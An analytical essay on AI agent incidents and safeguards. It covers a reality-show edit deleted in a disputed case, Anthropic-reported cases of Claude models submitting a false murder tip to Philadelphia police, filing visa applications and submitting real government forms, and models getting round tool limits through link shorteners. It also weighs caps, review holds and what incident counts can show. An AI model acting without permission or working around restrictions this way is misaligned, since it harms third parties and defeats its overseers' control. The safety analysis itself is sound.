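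TV4 disputes this. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing of an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation had found a "human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, and not AI. The two accounts could both be partly true, for example if an employee gave an agent the wrong instruction. But TV4 has not published its investigation, so the case is poor evidence about agents.

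The loss of Mastiff's edit is better evidence about backups, because TV4 acknowledges that Mastiff's backup failed. With a working copy, Mastiff could have restored the edit no matter who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can re-edit the season, but one of Aftonbladet's sources put the loss at several hundred days of work. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

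A backup protects best when it fails independently of the original. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of deleting its data by mistake, and a 10% chance that its backup does not work when needed. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the data is 0.2% a year. If one command deletes both copies, the chance is 2%. PocketOS was close to the second case, and it avoided permanent loss only because Railway could recover the data.

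A delay before deletion would probably have saved the edit too, if someone had noticed it was missing in time. Whether a cap would have helped depends on how Mastiff stored the season. Deleting a thousand separate files would have triggered a cap, but deleting a single project folder might not have.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites without permission. On 18 July 2026, in one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description nearby. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that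 the page described no suspect.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic could not have counted on the recipient to block the tip.

A velocity cap or an idempotency key would not have stopped an Anthropic model from sending a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, because the tip was a single message. Only a hold for review before sending could have stopped it, and the review would have needed a better rule than the agent's instructions. Those barred logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic said in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Software that checked the tip against those instructions might well have released it. A rule that treats every form on an outside website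 as irreversible would have held it for a person to review.

A delay before sending would not have stopped the false tip on its own, because nobody was checking. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). A 48-hour delay is long enough to cancel a database deletion because people complain within minutes when a database is missing, but they may never complain about a false message.

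Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that detect and block such actions. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the tools stopped every reported case in Anthropic's tests. This result is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. It would help to know how many new cases the tools catch and how many harmless submissions they block.

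### Forms submitted again and again

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026.

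A cap of one submission per test would have stopped 18 of the 19 applications in August if a single test produced them all, but none if each came from a separate test. In that case, only a limit shared across tests would have worked. An hourly cap is just as hard to judge because neither account gives the time between submissions. An idempotency key would have helped only if the applications were duplicates.

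Two other cases in Anthropic's report involve repeated submissions. An unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, it found the real website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic did not name the agency, so it is unclear whether these submissions were among the visa applications.

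In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Of the six incidents, this is the closest to a duplicate action. An idempotency key could have merged repeats of the same form, but the first submission was already a mistake. Software that held every "submit" command for review could have stopped all the submissions.

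None of the six failures is a double payment. The evidence for double payments comes from laboratory tests and developers' bug reports, such as the repeated charges in n8n that Zheng and colleagues found. A duplicate refund may also attract less attention than a deleted database, since the customer who receives $80 has little reason to complain.

Anthropic's report also supports the warning in *Let the Agent Do It?* that agents look for another path after a refusal. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Several models used link-shortening services to get around the web-fetching tool's length limit.

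### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports don't show how often agents fail. The number of published cases is roughly

*R* = *N* × *p* × *s*

where *N* is the number of actions agents take, *p* is the chance that an action goes wrong, and *s* is the share of failures that become public. Only *R* is visible. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells AI security software, advertises 188 cases. If one failure in ten becomes public, 188 cases imply 1,880 failures, but if one in a thousand does, they imply 188,000. Neither figure gives a failure rate without *N*. A list like this is useful for finding incidents to investigate, but the total is not evidence of how dangerous agents are.

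Publicity also depends on who complains and where. Crane's posts about PocketOS spread around the world. In the Railway support thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's own agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups after being asked to analyse a connection error. This is one customer's account, and it seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that the Railway agent holds destructive operations for the user to review, unless the customer approved the change without noticing or Railway added the review later.

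The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists three reports for PocketOS, but much of the coverage repeats Crane's posts, so having several articles does not make the event better established. Railway's confirmation of the call and the token adds more than another article would, because Railway was the other party involved.

The number of recorded cases can rise without any change in how agents behave. In October 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, so more cases will probably become known. Anthropic found most of its cases only after it began reviewing old transcripts in July, and it kept finding more as it widened the search.

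Tests are better for estimating rates because the tester knows how many attempts there were. KRDO reported that a British institute ran 122 cybersecurity challenges and found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. The rate would be 8.2% if the institute ran each challenge once, and 0.8% if it ran each ten times. Neither figure would apply to a refund agent, because the institute gave its agents internet access for tasks that involve breaking into systems.

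Near misses and prevented failures are the hardest to see. If a cap stops 99 runaway agents and misses one, the public learns about the one it missed. The other 99 appear only as refusals in a company's logs and look much like legitimate requests that the cap delayed. Railway could now provide some evidence of near misses by publishing how many API deletions its customers cancel within 48 hours, and how many of those deletions came from agents.
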